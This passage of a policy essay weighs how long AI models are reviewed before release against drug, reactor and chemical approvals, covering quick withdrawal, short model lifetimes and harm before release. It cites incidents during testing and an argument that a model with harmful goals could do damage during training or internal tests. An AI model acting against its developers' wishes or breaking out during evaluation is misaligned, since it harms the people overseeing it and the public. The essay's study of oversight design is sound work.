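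Drug regulators can withdraw a dangerous drug, but only after it has injured patients. The developer of a closed AI model can withdraw it much faster. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 in the afternoon, and ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported the shutdown the same evening. If harm builds up gradually, a quick withdrawal prevents most of it. For example, if harm would accumulate evenly over 180 days on sale and monitoring catches the flaw after 18, withdrawing the product then cuts the harm to a tenth and reduces the best length of review before release from 30 days to 7.

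That discount does not apply to open models or to flaws that allow one very damaging attack. In these cases, the evidence on hasty drug approvals probably understates the danger of rushed review, because a bad drug harms the people who take it, while a cyberattack or an engineered disease could harm people who never used the AI model.

AI models also go out of use much sooner than drugs. GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's newest major model for about eleven weeks before GPT-6 Astra replaced it, whereas a successful drug can stay in use for decades. The drug studies found the effects of rushed reviews by counting safety problems over many years. An AI model will usually be obsolete long before anyone could collect that much data, so evaluators will have to test it again after release to find what they missed.

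A thorough review of an AI model stays useful for a shorter time, unless its tests also work on the next model. Evaluators can save time by testing successive models from the same developer, as the NRC did when it reviewed NuScale's second reactor design, but they save less when a new generation behaves differently or the old tests are too easy for it.

AI reviews also have very few applicants. The estimate of how much extra staff shortened drug reviews comes from hundreds of applications, and no single company or official could have determined the result. The two restricted AI releases in June 2026 came from two companies, and a few officials decided each case. Staffing therefore probably explains less of the variation in AI review times, at least until a law specifies who decides. The findings on deadlines should carry over better because they describe what happens to reviewers' work when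 time runs out, which doesn't depend on how many companies apply.

The largest difference between AI and nuclear power, chemicals or drugs is that an AI model can cause harm before its review begins. A reactor cannot run without a licence, and a new chemical cannot legally go into production until the EPA has decided on it. Drug trials carry risks, but only for a limited group of volunteers. A developer can use an AI model inside the company as soon as training ends, and sometimes during training. The Hugging Face break-in and the July incident at UK AISI both happened during tests.

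Axios reported that Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, concludes that external release is "no longer the important barrier for harm". He argues that a capable AI model with harmful goals would already do damage during training or internal tests. On this view, extra days of review before release come too late. Apollo Research places evaluators inside a developer, so it stands to gain if others accept this argument, but the two incidents are evidence for it.

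The formula gives a partial answer. A release review can't prevent harm that happens before release, so such harm lowers f. If half the expected harm comes during training and internal use, the best release review is again 23 days, and reducing the other half requires earlier checks. More testing also adds some risk, since the tests themselves can go wrong. If that risk counts as an extra half unit against each day of testing, the original best length falls from 30 days to 26.

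Hobbhahn's argument applies best to AI models that act against their developers' wishes. Most criminals who want a model's help with a cyberattack get access only when the developer releases it, so a review before release can still reduce the harm from such attacks, particularly for open models.
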